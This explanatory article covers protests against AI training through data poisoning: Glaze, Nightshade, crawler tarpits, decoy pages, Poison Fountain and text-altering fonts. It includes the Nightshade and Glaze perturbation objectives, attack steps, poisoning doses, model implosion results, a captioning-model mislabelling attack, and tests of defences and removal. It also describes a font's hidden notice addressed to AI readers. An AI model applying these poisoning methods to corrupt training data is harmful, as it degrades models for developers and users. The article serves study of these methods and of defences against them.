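# Poisoning scraped data as a protest against AI training: Glaze, Nightshade, crawler tarpits and decoy pages

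## What the protest is and how a web page becomes training data

Some artists and website owners deliberately alter what AI companies collect from the web. The companies gather text and pictures to train their models using crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Illustrators run a picture through software that slightly changes its pixels before they post it. Site owners serve crawlers machine-generated pages, which may contain accurate but irrelevant text, nonsense, or code with deliberate errors. Press coverage tends to call all of this "poisoning". In computer science, data poisoning has a narrower meaning, which is altering or adding training data so that a model trained on it behaves worse or differently. An illustrator who wants a model to fail at copying her and a programmer who wants chatbots in general to malfunction have different goals, so a tool that works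 for one may be useless to the other.

The participants are a mixed group. Scientific American describes an illustrator, Zakuga, who runs every piece of her art through Nightshade and then Glaze, two free programs from a computer science laboratory at the University of Chicago. Glaze disguises an artist's style, while Nightshade tries to teach a model a false association, such as linking cows with handbags. A pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, wrote Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, offers its customers a maze of its own. Poison Fountain is a server of faulty code for other sites to pass on. The claim that the people behind it work for major US AI companies comes from an anonymous source, whose account Futurism relayed from The Register.

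TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement to feed models bad data, but poisoning in the strict sense seems to be a small part of what people do. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dated November 2022 to June 2026, and identified 3,312 actions against AI in them. In the communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted crawling or training data, mostly by altering images to protect them. Only 4.6% of all actions involved data poisoning. The count includes actions that people only discussed, and it covers only Reddit, so it is a better guide to what protesters have in mind than to what they have done.

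### From a posted page to a trained model

Suppose an illustrator posts a painting of a dog on a portfolio site, and a hobbyist posts a guide to mending kettles on a blog the same day.

A crawler reaches each site by following a link. Its operator may have programmed it to first read robots.txt, a file in which a site states which crawlers may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. Tarpits and decoy pages act when the crawler requests a page. A tarpit is software that answers a crawler with endless generated pages that link to one another. A decoy page is a generated page, hidden from human visitors, that a site serves to suspected crawlers in place of real content. Both can have an effect even if no model trains on their output, because each request for a generated page uses a little of the crawler operator's time and bandwidth.

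The crawler's operator stores what it fetches. Some AI developers keep their own collections, and others start from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Large image datasets often contain only web addresses and captions, so whoever trains on one has to download the pictures afresh. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an attacker could have spent about $60 on expired web domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In principle, an illustrator can similarly replace the picture at its original address with an altered file, but this won't affect anyone who has already downloaded the original.

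The kettle guide now enters a curation pipeline, the sequence of filters that turns crawled pages into a corpus. In a typical pipeline, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, software extracts the main text from the page's code, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality, and removes near-duplicates. If forty other sites have copied the guide, this last step removes most of the copies. Some developers add a classifier trained to score quality, and code is also checked for licence, syntax and structure. The text that remains is the pretraining corpus. None of these filters establishes whether the advice about kettles is correct. Poisoning services, which supply deliberately faulty text or code for other sites to pass on to crawlers, rely on this, but their output still has to look good enough to pass the filters and then has to affect training. Some newer tools interfere earlier,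 when the text is extracted. The extraction software usually reads the page's code and not the page as a browser displays it, so a special font can show a human reader one word while the code contains another.

The painting is handled differently, because an image generator learns from pictures paired with words. The words usually come from the alt text, a description the site's owner puts in the page's code, or from a captioning model the developer runs over the images. Filters can discard pairs whose words plainly don't match the picture. Shawn Shan, the lead student author of the Nightshade paper, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that anyone can post a cat with the alt text "a picture of a dog", but a machine can easily catch the error. His team therefore put the mismatch into the pixels. Glaze and Nightshade both add a perturbation, a small computed change that people barely notice but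 that shifts how a model represents the image. The artist adds it before publication and it takes effect only in training, so it has to survive the copying, resizing and filtering in between.

### Base models, fine-tuning and continued training

A base model is the general model a developer trains on a very large dataset before anyone adapts it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small dataset, such as 20 works by one artist. Home users do this with Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, often using LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The adapted model imitates the artist whenever a prompt contains her name. Continued training updates a base model with newly collected data instead of retraining it from scratch.

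The three give a protester very different amounts of influence. An illustrator who has treated everything she ever posted may control all 20 images in somebody's fine-tuning set, but those 20 would make up only four billionths of a dataset of five billion images. Glaze is accordingly meant for artists whose styles someone tries to copy by fine-tuning. Its team warns that it does little or nothing for styles that base models have already learned, such as impressionism, Van Gogh or the look of the game Genshin Impact.

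Nightshade is meant for the larger target. It is designed to attack one concept at a time, meaning a word or style used in prompts, such as "dog" or "fantasy art", so that images poisoned for "dog" compete only with other pictures of dogs. Shan agreed with Keegan that the method can't affect images that companies have already scraped, and nothing artists post later changes a finished model. Nightshade therefore depends on developers collecting more data. In late 2023 Shan thought they might pause because they already had plenty, but that models would eventually have to learn about new things.

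If a developer scrapes new images to continue training an existing model, the poison has to overwrite what the model has already learned from clean pictures, such as what a dog looks like. But the new batch may be far smaller than the original dataset, which gives each poisoned image more weight. Only experiments on continued training, rather than on models trained from scratch, can show which effect matters more.

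### The grievances

Artists were the first to complain. According to Communications of the ACM, one emailed Ben Zhao, the computer scientist who leads the Chicago work, to ask whether his earlier tool Fawkes might protect her art. Zhao didn't see the connection. Then image generators such as Midjourney became famous, and he and his colleagues joined a video call with more than 500 artists, who talked about lost income and strangers producing work in their styles without permission.

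The Glaze team describes two separate complaints from artists. Many discovered that their pictures were in LAION-5B, a dataset developers have used to train image generators, without their consent, credit or payment. Many also found poor imitations of their work online, often with their names still in the files' metadata. Training a base model involves scraping on a vast scale, but mimicry needs only a few images and a home computer, so it would continue even if a company stopped scraping. Writers have a version of the first complaint. Thomson, Angus and colleagues (2026), in *Manners for machines*, note that AI companies have used pirated books and articles as well as material scraped from public sites.

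Website owners can use a robots.txt file to refuse crawlers, but many say that crawlers ignore it. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue that the old exchange of content for acknowledgement and traffic has broken down. They cite a report by TollBit which found that 30% of scrapes violated explicit robots.txt instructions, though TollBit has an interest in the result because it sells publishers the means to charge bots for access. Site owners also have trouble keeping the file up to date because companies run several bots and often rename them, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. Illustrators have even less control. A study by researchers in San Diego and Chicago, summarised by UC San Diego, found that most artists have no access to tools that block crawlers, and those who do don't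 know how to use them.

AI crawlers also put a load on servers. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reports that in March 2025 they sent the company's network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all the requests it saw. That suggests a modest burden on average, but the burden is very uneven. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's crawler hit the repair company iFixit more than a million times in one day, and that OpenAI's hit a joke website more than three million times in one day. iFixit is the more telling case, because the joke site's billions of interlinked pages made it almost an accidental tarpit. Even a defender of open crawling, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, conceded that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline.

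Poison Fountain grew out of a different worry. Its founders say they agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Paying licence fees and restraining crawlers would not address that worry.

### What the makers say they want

The tools serve four aims: protecting the user's own style or pages, raising the crawler's costs, damaging models, and pushing companies to license work or respect opt-outs. Most makers state more than one aim.

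Glaze comes closest to pure protection. Its team presents it as a stopgap that a future algorithm may defeat, useful while courts and regulators catch up. Cloudflare built AI Labyrinth mainly to make crawling more expensive. The company had found that blocking a bot alerts its operator, who then changes tactics, so AI Labyrinth leads suspected crawlers into a set of generated pages to waste their time. A visitor that goes four links deep is very likely to be a bot, which also helps Cloudflare recognise it next time. Because the company did not want to spread misinformation, it filled the pages with material based on real science but irrelevant to the site. If a model trained on those pages turned out fine, that would not mean AI Labyrinth had failed.

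Aaron B advertises Nepenthes for several purposes. A site owner can use it "defensively", to bury the real pages under so many false addresses that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or "offensively", to use up the crawler's resources and fill its operator's disks with rubbish. Aaron B described the aim to 404 Media in more political terms, as "causing real pain to those above". The declared aim of iocaine, a tarpit modelled on Nepenthes, has changed over time. Its developer described version 1.1.0 as purely a generator of garbage, but in the documentation for version 2.4.0, the purpose is to reduce the load that crawlers put on a server.

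The founders of Poison Fountain write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They ask site owners to hide links to their faulty material in ordinary pages. A plugin for the forum software Discourse, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, adds these links automatically and, by default, marks the poisoned pages as off limits in robots.txt. Crawlers that obey the file never collect the poison, so for forum owners who use the plugin, the damage also serves as a penalty for ignoring an opt-out.

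Nightshade is the hardest to classify. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024) at its release, the team said the goal was "not to break models" but to make unlicensed data more expensive, until licensing pictures from their creators becomes a viable alternative. Yet Nightshade works by damaging models. Zhao says in InformationWeek's *A Lesson in Nightshade and Defenses Against GenAI Content Abuses* that once enough treated images add up, "models start to break down". Shan told Keegan that if companies detect and discard the treated images, "in some sense, we also win", because the artists wanted their pictures kept out of training. By that standard, a perfect filter would be a partial success for Nightshade, whereas one that caught all of Poison Fountain's code would defeat that project.

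### Timeline and newer tools

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Chicago team releases Glaze; a version that runs in a web browser follows in August |
| October 2023 | The same team publishes the Nightshade paper |
| January 2024 | Nightshade becomes available to artists |
| January 2025 | Aaron B releases Nepenthes |
| March 2025 | Cloudflare announces AI Labyrinth |
| January 2026 | Poison Fountain begins operating |

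Cloudflare was still offering its maze in August 2026, when it last updated its *AI Labyrinth* documentation page. Developers have meanwhile applied the idea to other media. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that HarmonyCloak adds imperceptible noise to instrumental music, which brings a model's training error close to zero so that there is nothing left for it to learn. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed a method for photographs and artwork with partners including the University of Chicago, and announced it in *New research could block AI learning from your online content* (2025).

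The most recent efforts target text. Ghost Font, from July 2026, uses movement to make words legible, so it works only as a video or GIF, according to Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*. The same article describes ShieldFont, a web font that shows readers the real text while the page's code contains altered wording. About a quarter of the words are swapped, according to TechSpot. ShieldFont's makers say it is "not an anti-AI project". They wanted a self-enforcing opt-out after seeing crawlers bypass robots.txt.

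RMIT University, the Australian Writers' Guild and the advertising agency TBWA\Melbourne launched the font Sans AI in December 2026, according to *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI* (Bledsoe, 2026). MacWright (2026) examined its output in *Sans AI* and found that the version for web pages replaces each letter with an arbitrary code that only an embedded font can draw. It also inserts a hidden notice that the author refuses consent to any AI use, and a request that the AI system tell its user this. The request makes sense only for retrieval, in which a chatbot reads live web pages while answering, and not for training.

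A test of Sans AI also involved a model reading a document on request. The Inclusive Lens' blogger, who uses a screen reader, gave Anthropic's model Claude a one-page PDF made with the tool (*Sans AI reads fine to AI*, 2026). Extracting the text produced nothing, but Claude then looked at the page as an image and read all nine paragraphs. The blogger's screen reader got no text from the file. An assistant can evidently get round the font for a single document, but a developer preparing billions of pages for training would have to render each one as an image, which takes much more computation than reading the code.

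## Laboratory tests of Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade use almost the same mathematics. Each program computes a perturbation that moves a picture's features, the numbers a model uses to represent an image, close to those of another picture. The part of the model that computes features is called the feature extractor. Glaze moves the features toward those of a copy of the same artwork in a different style, while Nightshade moves them toward those of a picture of a different thing. The Chicago team that wrote both programs ran most of the experiments described here, and the main ones used models from 2022 and 2023.

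### How Glaze alters a picture

The team's earlier tool, Fawkes, protects photographs of faces by moving their features towards another person's. Shan, Cryan and colleagues report in *Glaze* (2023) that this worked badly on art. When they adapted Fawkes to paintings, only 41% of the artists who judged the results considered the protection successful.

Their explanation is that the two kinds of model keep different information. A face recogniser's features mostly describe who the person is. An image generator has to be able to rebuild a whole picture from its features, so they also describe the objects, layout and colours. A perturbation that tries to change all of these wastes most of its strength on features other than the artist's style. An illustrator of mountain landscapes, for example, wants to stop a model from copying her style, and doesn't need to stop it from learning to draw mountains.

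Glaze isolates an artist's style indirectly, because no formula defines style, and it starts by choosing a different style as a target. It averages the features of the artist's works and measures the distance from that average to each candidate style (there were 1,119 in the experiments). It keeps the candidates whose distance falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles and picks one at random. If the target were too close to the artist's own style, as Fauvism is to Impressionism, viewers might not notice anything wrong with the imitations. The paper advises artists to use the same target for all their work, so that every picture shifts the model in the same direction.

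Next, a style-transfer model repaints the picture. It might turn a realistic charcoal portrait into an oil painting in Van Gogh's style, with the same sitter and pose. Since the content hardly changes, the two versions' features differ mostly in style.

Glaze then goes back to the original and searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the original artwork, T the target style, Ω(x, T) the repainted copy, and Φ the feature extractor. The left term is the squared distance between the features of the repainted copy and those of the altered original. Reducing it leads the model to treat the charcoal portrait as though it were the Van Gogh. The right term limits how visible the change can be, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. The penalty is zero while LPIPS stays under the limit p, and above p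 it grows at a rate set by α. The team used a limit of 0.05 in most of its tests. Computing one perturbation took a little over a minute on a graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

The artist posts the altered original, and nobody sees the repainted copy. If someone fine-tunes a model on her pictures, the model connects her name with features somewhere between her style and the target style. A weak perturbation may not change a face recogniser's yes-or-no answer, but an image generator blends what it has learned, so even a partial shift can spoil the imitation by putting thick oil brushstrokes into a realistic portrait.

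### How artists rated the imitations

To test this, the team copied the methods that mimics use. Four working artists supplied between 26 and 34 private pieces each, and the team checked that none of these pieces appeared in the public datasets used to train base models. The team also included work by 195 historical painters, 30 pieces each. For each artist, they generated captions automatically, added the artist's name, and fine-tuned a model on 80% of the works. They then prompted the model with the captions of the remaining works. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was then the latest version, and DALL·E-mega, a weaker open model based on an early OpenAI design.

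Artists recruited through professional networks looked at four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The success rate is the percentage who chose "successful" or "very successful". With Stable Diffusion, Glaze raised the success rate from 4.6% to 94.3% for the four living artists and from 4.2% to 93.3% for the historical painters. DALL·E-mega's imitations were so poor that around 30% of raters called the protection successful when there was none, and Glaze raised that to about 97%.

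These raters weren't neutral. In the same study, 97% of the artists said that AI mimicry would make some artists' jobs less secure, and they were asked how well the protection worked. But they gave unprotected work low scores, so they weren't approving everything they saw. A bigger problem with interpreting the numbers is that protection counts as "successful" whether the imitation is a competent picture in another style or just a bad picture. Both outcomes serve the artist's purpose, but the 94% doesn't measure how often Glaze steers a model to the chosen target. The team also used the image-and-text model CLIP to check automatically whether an imitation still belonged to the artist's genre. This gave a similar result, but it can only detect changes large enough to alter the genre.

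Most artists seemed willing to accept the changes to their pictures. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the first survey said they would post a picture altered at the 0.05 limit. Almost a third said they would still post one altered at 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible. The higher limit adds little protection, raising the success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%.

Protection stayed above 90% even when the artist and the mimic used different feature extractors. It was about 92% against scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model and training method the team didn't know. A mimic might generate many pictures and keep the best, so the team also tried 100 versions per prompt. In 4.3% of cases at least one version matched the artist's genre, but the matching versions tended to be of low quality.

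For an established artist, the most useful of these tests is the one in which only a quarter of her pictures were perturbed. Glaze's success rate was still 87.2%. This result assumes that the mimic trains on a mixture of perturbed and unperturbed pictures. A mimic who trains only on pictures she posted before Glaze existed avoids the perturbation entirely, and Shan and colleagues acknowledge that established artists remain exposed in this way.

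The paper's good results for historical painters seem to conflict with the Glaze website's warning that the program does little for styles a base model already knows. This is probably because the experiment required the mimic to fine-tune a model. Someone who wants a fake Van Gogh has no reason to do that, since an ordinary prompt to the base model will produce one, so the paper's high success rate for Van Gogh applies to a form of mimicry that hardly anyone would attempt.

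All these figures also depend on how hard the mimic tries to clean the pictures first, and independent researchers have since cleaned them more successfully than the team did in its own tests.

### Concept sparsity and the making of a poisoned dog

Nightshade targets models trained on hundreds of millions of images. Traditional poisoning attacks needed nearly 20% of the training data to be poisoned, which seems impractical at that scale.

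Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, argue that the number of poisoned images should be compared with the number of clean images of the same concept, rather than with the whole dataset. When someone asks for a dragon, the model relies mainly on what it learned from pictures captioned as dragons. The team counted the words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a selection of about 600 million image-text pairs from the LAION collection. They found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000, which they call concept sparsity. A caption can concern dogs without containing the word "dog", so the number of clean pictures that help to teach a concept is somewhat larger than the word count, but still a tiny fraction of the dataset.

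The simplest way to exploit this is to mislabel pictures. An attacker who wants a model to produce cats when asked for dogs posts photographs of cats with captions about dogs. The team tested this as a baseline, and it worked but needed hundreds of samples per concept. Nightshade is designed to need fewer samples and to hide the mismatch from filters.

The attacker first searches a large collection of captions about dogs for those whose representations in the model are closest to the concept "dog". "A photo of a dog on a lawn" is a good choice because most of what the model learns from it will concern dogs. A caption about a wedding that also mentions a dog would spread the effect over brides, flowers and cake. The attacker then picks at random from the best candidates to avoid leaving a recognisable pattern.

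The attacker then needs target pictures of cats, which the paper calls anchor images, and gets them by prompting an image generator with "a photo of a cat". Real photographs would work less well because they vary in pose, lighting and surroundings, so their effects on the model would partly cancel out. Generated cats are closer to how a model represents a typical cat, so they change the model more consistently in one direction.

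Finally, the attacker takes the real photograph of a dog that belongs to each chosen caption and computes a perturbation that minimises

‖F(x_t + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − 0.07, 0)

F is the feature extractor, x_t is the photograph of the dog, and x_a is the generated image of a cat. The formula is the same as Glaze's, except that the cat image replaces the repainted copy and the limit on visible change is slightly looser. The attacker adds the altered photograph, with its accurate caption, to the poisoned set.

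A person who checks the image and its caption sees a dog and the word "dog". Training on the pair shifts a model toward associating that word with features close to those of a cat. One such sample has very little effect, but with enough of them, the model produces a cat when asked for a dog.

An artist who uses the released program has less freedom than the attacker in the paper. She starts with her own pictures and often can't choose the text paired with them in a dataset.

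### Results for single concepts

The team tested four models. They trained one from scratch on 1 million pairs and updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL (the larger version of Stable Diffusion released in 2023) and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pairs each. They attacked 121 concepts, including everyday objects and art styles, with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned samples at a time. They then used CLIP and human judges to assess the pictures the models produced.

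Fifty poisoned samples were enough to do visible damage. According to Shan and colleagues, fewer than 100 can take complete control of what SDXL produces for a given prompt. The attack also worked on the model trained from scratch. Earlier training on many clean pictures of dogs did not protect an existing model in updates of this size.

The size of the update matters a great deal. If the 100,000 clean pairs were a representative sample of LAION-Aesthetic, a concept that appears in 0.04% of captions would have about 40 clean pictures in the update. Most concepts would have fewer, though very common words would have more. 100 poisoned samples would outnumber those 40 clean pictures by more than two to one, so the poison may well account for most of what the model newly learns about the attacked concept, even though it makes up only 0.1% of the update.

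The team also measured how the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the amount of clean data about a concept. The relation was roughly linear, and on average an attack succeeded when the poisoned samples amounted to about 2% of the clean data related to its target. For large collections, this figure is more useful than "100 samples" because it accounts for the amount of clean data. Applying it to hundreds of millions of pictures, however, assumes that the relation stays linear far beyond the sizes tested.

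Nightshade's damage also spreads to related concepts, which bears on whether the attack could matter outside the laboratory. A model poisoned on "dog" also produced wrong images for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", while prompts for unrelated things came out normally. The effect weakened as the distance between the model's representations of the two words grew. This spread makes the attack harder to evade by rewording a prompt. Artists who target related concepts should also reinforce each other to some degree, although much would depend on whether they steer the model towards the same wrong concept.

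Attacks also carried over from one model to another. A protester has to compute the perturbation with one model's feature extractor and can't know which model will eventually train on her picture. When the team made the poison with one of its four models and used it on another, the success rate was never below 72%.

The attack still worked after the team trained a poisoned model on 200,000 more clean samples. A developer therefore can't count on further training with ordinary pictures to undo the damage.

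### The attack on 250 concepts

In the paper's most quoted result, the team poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, and the model got worse even at unrelated prompts. It scored below AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, on picture quality and on how well pictures matched their prompts. The abstract describes this as disabling the model for any and all prompts.

At 100 samples per concept, the attack used 25,000 poisoned images. The team mixed these with 100,000 clean ones, so one image in five was poisoned. (An appendix gives the number of clean pairs in these updates as 50,000, which would make it one in three.) The paper opens by contrasting Nightshade with older attacks that needed poison approaching 20% of the training data, but its most dramatic experiment used at least that much. The claim of great efficiency applies to attacks on single concepts, which needed to poison about 0.1% of the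 update data, and not to breaking a whole model.

The result is still strange, because at least two-thirds of the images were clean and the model failed on concepts that nobody had attacked. To find out why, members of the same laboratory poisoned up to 500 common nouns, with only 40 samples each, in a training set of 50,000 pairs (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*). They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a seashell and a balloon, neither of which was poisoned or related to anything that was. The pictures became incoherent as the number of poisoned concepts grew, a collapse the team calls implosion. Maps of which parts of an image the model connected with the word "seashell" turned into scattered noise.

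Ding and colleagues' explanation treats training as an attempt to match two networks of points, one of texts and one of images. Within each network, similar items lie close together. Clean training pairs are mostly consistent with a single way of fitting the networks together. Every poisoned concept adds pairs that pull some word towards the wrong region, which makes the matching harder. They define a measure of this difficulty and prove that it rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They also conjecture, based on experiments, that a real model then fails to match the networks and learns a distorted average.

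The experiments included SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table shows the share of generated pictures that passed automatic tests for both matching the prompt and visual appeal. For these runs the team used plainly mislabelled images instead of perturbed ones.

| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned share of training pairs | Usable pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Usable pictures, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
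| 0 | 0% | 89.1% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 8% | 18.1% | 49.5% |
| 250 | 20% | 17.0% | 45.6% |
| 500 | 40% | 11.6% | 38.4% |

Most of the damage had already occurred at 100 concepts, when the poisoned share was 8%. This result is more impressive than the original experiment in that it needed far less poison. But SDXL wasn't disabled either, since nearly half of its pictures still passed both tests with 250 concepts poisoned. A developer would never release such a model, and in that sense the attack succeeded, but "unable to generate images" overstates the damage.

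The figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 look worse, but they depend heavily on the test of visual appeal. With 250 concepts poisoned, only 28% of its pictures passed that test, while 81% still passed the test for matching the prompt. Ding and colleagues report that many of the pictures were a single block of colour, which makes the 81% hard to trust. They suspect that the newer models' feature extractors and decoders, trained on higher-quality pictures, are less stable on unusual input.

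Perturbed images also caused implosion, but the attacker had to poison more concepts than with mislabelled images to do the same damage. In the earlier tests, Nightshade needed fewer samples than mislabelling did. The results probably differ because the mislabelled pictures in the later study were generated as typical examples of the wrong concept, so they had the advantage of Nightshade's anchors without having to be hidden inside a picture of something else. For a protester, this means that perturbation conceals the poison but makes it somewhat less potent.

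Protesters acting independently would not have to agree on a list of popular words to cause general degradation, meaning a loss of quality across a model's ordinary outputs. The team compared an attack on the 500 most common nouns with one on 500 much rarer nouns, ranked between about 1,500 and 2,000 in frequency. For concepts that neither attack had poisoned, 37.5% of pictures were usable after the first attack and 39.2% after the second. The wrong target for each word was also random. Protesters would still need a few dozen consistent samples for each of a hundred or more concepts, all in a fairly small training set.

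A developer whose model implodes can simply go back to a copy saved before the update. Ding and colleagues recommend this because they found that the usual defences against poisoning couldn't prevent the collapse or repair it efficiently. The company would therefore lose the work that went into the update but keep the old model. That loss fits Nightshade's stated purpose of making unlicensed data more expensive.

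Researchers outside Chicago now treat implosion as an established phenomenon. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Someone who plants many backdoors wants the model to keep working normally, so the paper proposes a way to prevent implosion.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Nightshade experiments on a model newer than SDXL, which was released in mid-2023. The implosion study also tested nothing newer than SDXL. The closest thing to a test on a newer model again comes from the Chicago laboratory, but it uses a different attack.

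In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 image generators. Three had no documentation of their training captions. Of the other ten, every one released since OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2023 had used a captioning model, so alt text is now much less important for training.

Replacing scraped captions with machine-generated ones defeats the crude baseline of mislabelling pictures. If a protester posts a cat labelled "dog", the captioning model will describe a cat, and the false label disappears. This doesn't work against Nightshade, because the model will caption a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog, which is the caption the attack needs.

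Wu and colleagues' new attack targets the captioning model by perturbing a picture of a statue, for example, so that the model describes a cat. The picture then enters the training data with a false caption generated by the developer's own model. To test the effect of such pairs, the team fine-tuned several generators on 12,500 pairs and tried to poison 25 concepts with 125 samples each. The attacked concept was missing from 95% of the relevant pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% in SDXL and 99% in FLUX, a model from August 2024 with a different architecture. Ordinary mislabelled pairs, which the team added without passing them through a captioning model, had a 100% success rate on FLUX.

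FLUX evidently learns false associations as readily as its predecessors do, at least when the dose is as high as it was here, with a quarter of all training pairs poisoned. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, though, 25 poisoned samples for a concept were enough to make more than 60% of the pictures of that concept wrong, compared with about 9% for a clean model. The team also trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, and the poisoning had a success rate of 97%.

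None of this shows that a Nightshade picture would harm FLUX. The captioning attack puts false image-caption pairs into the data, and any model trained on them is taught the same error. A Nightshade pair looks correct, so the harm depends entirely on whether the new model's feature extractor responds to the perturbation as the attacker intended. The laboratory has published two different views on whether it will. The Nightshade paper reports success rates of 72% or more when poison made for one model was used on another. Wu and colleagues write that poison of this kind, when computed for one model, is "likely to have low impact on other models".

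They offer no new measurement to support that, so the 72% remains the better evidence for the models it covers. However, some of those models shared parts. Ding and colleagues explain that the Stable Diffusion 2 models use the same feature extractor as version 1, and that SDXL uses a retrained one of the same design. Shared parts can't fully explain the result, because the test also included DeepFloyd, which has a different design. But later feature extractors may differ more than these did. Updating a current model with pictures treated by the released version of Nightshade would settle the matter, provided the program was not built around that model's feature extractor.

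## Tests of whether image perturbations can be found and removed

Even if Nightshade still works on the newest image generators, it has no effect unless treated pictures reach training with their perturbations intact. A developer that detects treated pictures may discard them, which is enough for an illustrator who only wants her work left out of training. But the developer may instead remove the perturbations and train on the pictures, in which case the treatment hasn't helped her.

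### The filters the Nightshade team tried

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues tested several defences against their own attack, using 300 poisoned samples for each concept, and found that none was very effective. They favoured the developer by assuming that it knows how Nightshade works and has a copy of the model that the attacker used to compute the perturbations.

| Defence | Share of poisoned pairs caught | Share of flagged pairs that were poisoned | Fall in the attack's success rate |
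|---|---|---|---|
| Discard pairs with unusually high training loss | 47% | 73% | under 5 points |
| Discard pairs whose caption fits the picture badly | 47% | 63% | under 4 points |
| Discard pairs with unusual gradients | under 32% | – | – |
| Replace every caption with a machine-written one | – | – | under 6 points |

Training loss measures how far a model's output is from the right answer for a given pair. Poisoned pairs should have a high loss in a clean model, because a caption about a dog is paired with a picture whose features are close to a cat's. But web datasets are full of strange pictures and careless captions that also produce a high loss. The filter missed 159 of the 300 poisoned samples, more than enough for the attack to succeed, and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean pairs. At that rate, it would discard about 60 million good pictures from a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic.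 Shan and colleagues add that a model needs unusual pictures to handle unusual requests.

The 73% in the table overstates how well this filter would work in practice, because it depends on the share of poisoned pictures in the test data. If one picture in a thousand were poisoned and the filter's error rates stayed the same, only about one in 200 flagged pictures would be poisoned.

A developer can look for badly fitting captions with an alignment model, which scores how well a text describes a picture. This method caught 89% of crudely mislabelled pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's. The team's explanation is that alignment models mostly keep information about what a picture shows, whereas an image generator has to preserve fine detail. A perturbation computed for the generator therefore has little effect on the alignment score. Most captioning models build on alignment models, which is why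 the machine-written captions usually still named the poisoned concept or something related to it.

A pair's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. Searching for outlier gradients found fewer than a third of the poisoned pairs, again while flagging 10% of the clean ones.

Shan and colleagues also considered whether a developer could detect poisoning by watching for a sudden rise in pictures of one concept. They repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and found that over 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% by chance. Adding 300 poisoned samples changed the frequency of most attacked concepts by less than that. But this test concerned the model trained from scratch. In a representative update of 100,000 pairs, most concepts would have fewer than 40 clean pictures, so 300 new ones would stand out. Counting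 pictures might therefore work best for small updates, where Nightshade needs the fewest samples.

The paper leaves for future work the possibility that a developer could customise an alignment model to respond to Nightshade's perturbations. More directly, a developer with a copy of Nightshade can treat as many of its own pictures as it likes and train a detector on the original and treated versions. Another team did this less than two years later.

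### Cleaning pictures to imitate an artist

A mimic who wants to fine-tune a model on one artist's work can't just discard the Glaze-treated pictures, and has to remove the protection or find a training method it doesn't affect.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Like Glaze, Mist targets the feature extractor. Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, the part of an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They assumed the best case for the artist, in which every picture a mimic could find was protected.

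The researchers chose ordinary techniques that need little expertise. Most of these treat the perturbation as noise. A model trained to restore damaged pictures produces a plausible clean version of the image, which usually removes the small, precisely computed changes.

The team measured the remaining protection by showing people pairs of imitations. One came from a model fine-tuned on protected pictures, usually after cleaning, and the other from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals. Five people judged each pair, for ten prompts per artist. If cleaning removes all the protection, people can only guess and will choose the imitation made from cleaned pictures about 50% of the time. A result near 0% means the protection held.

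The most effective method raised the median artist's score above 40% for each of the three tools. Contemporary artists fared no better than historical ones, at 43.5% against 42.2%. This matters because the Glaze team had criticised an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, for working mainly on famous historical artists whose styles the base model already knew.

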